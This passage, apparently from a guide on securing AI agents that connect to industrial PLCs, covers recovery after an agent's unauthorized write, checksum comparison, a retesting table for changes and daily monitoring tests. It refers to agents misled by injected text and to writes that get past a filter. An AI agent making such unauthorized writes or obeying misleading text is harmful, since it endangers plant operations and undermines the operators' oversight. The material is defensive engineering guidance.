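If a supplier hosts the model, the utility should immediately ask the supplier to keep its own records, because it might otherwise delete them on a schedule.

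Next, the engineer compares the PLC's program with a trusted copy kept in storage that nobody can alter. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, makes this quick because almost any change to the program produces a different number. But the checksum may not cover values stored separately from the program. In the factory scenario, the program was intact and only a setting was wrong. The engineer therefore also needs a list of the approved values for every setpoint, mode and alarm threshold, and should also check the drives and the filter.

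Powell and colleagues' team resets the PLC, reloads the trusted program and compares checksums, which needs an outage of about four hours. Investigators have the original engineering laptop, so the team has to move the software licence to another one. The station should have a second laptop ready. If no trusted copy of the program exists, lecture notes from LMU (2026) suggest asking the vendor or integrator to review the program before staff restore it.

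The agent stays disconnected until the engineer knows how the write got through and has repeated the acceptance test. If a recent update caused the problem, the utility can return to the previous version, provided it kept one. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to rehearse their response to a compromised agent. A rehearsal at night would show whether the person on duty can find and apply the firewall block.

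### Changes that require a retest

A passed test applies only to the equipment, software and connections that the engineer tested.

| Change | What may be different | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | How often the agent attempts a write | Trials with ordinary data and with misleading text |
| New tool or connector | What the agent can reach and change | The whole test |
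| New filter firmware or rules | Which requests pass, and what happens during a restart | Every request type, the controller check and the restart |
| New PLC firmware or program | Which codes the PLC accepts, and what each address controls | Every request type and the controller check |
| New vendor connection or other network change | Whether a path now bypasses the filter | The inventory, then every request type over any new path |
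| New source of text | Who can influence the agent | Trials with misleading text |

Changing the model doesn't by itself invalidate the filter's test results, because the filter handles the same requests in the same way whichever model sends them. Frequent model updates are therefore manageable when a tested filter protects the plant.

Suppliers don't always announce changes, so the contract should require notice of new model versions, and the agent's software should record the version with every report. CISA also wants vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Such a disclosure is a reason to retest even if nothing at the station has changed.

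Some changes will still go unnoticed, so a small automatic test should run at a fixed time every day. A script on the agent's computer tries to write to the spare register. The filter should refuse the request, and the logged refusal should trigger an alert. If no alert appears, the monitoring has failed, even if the filter still works.
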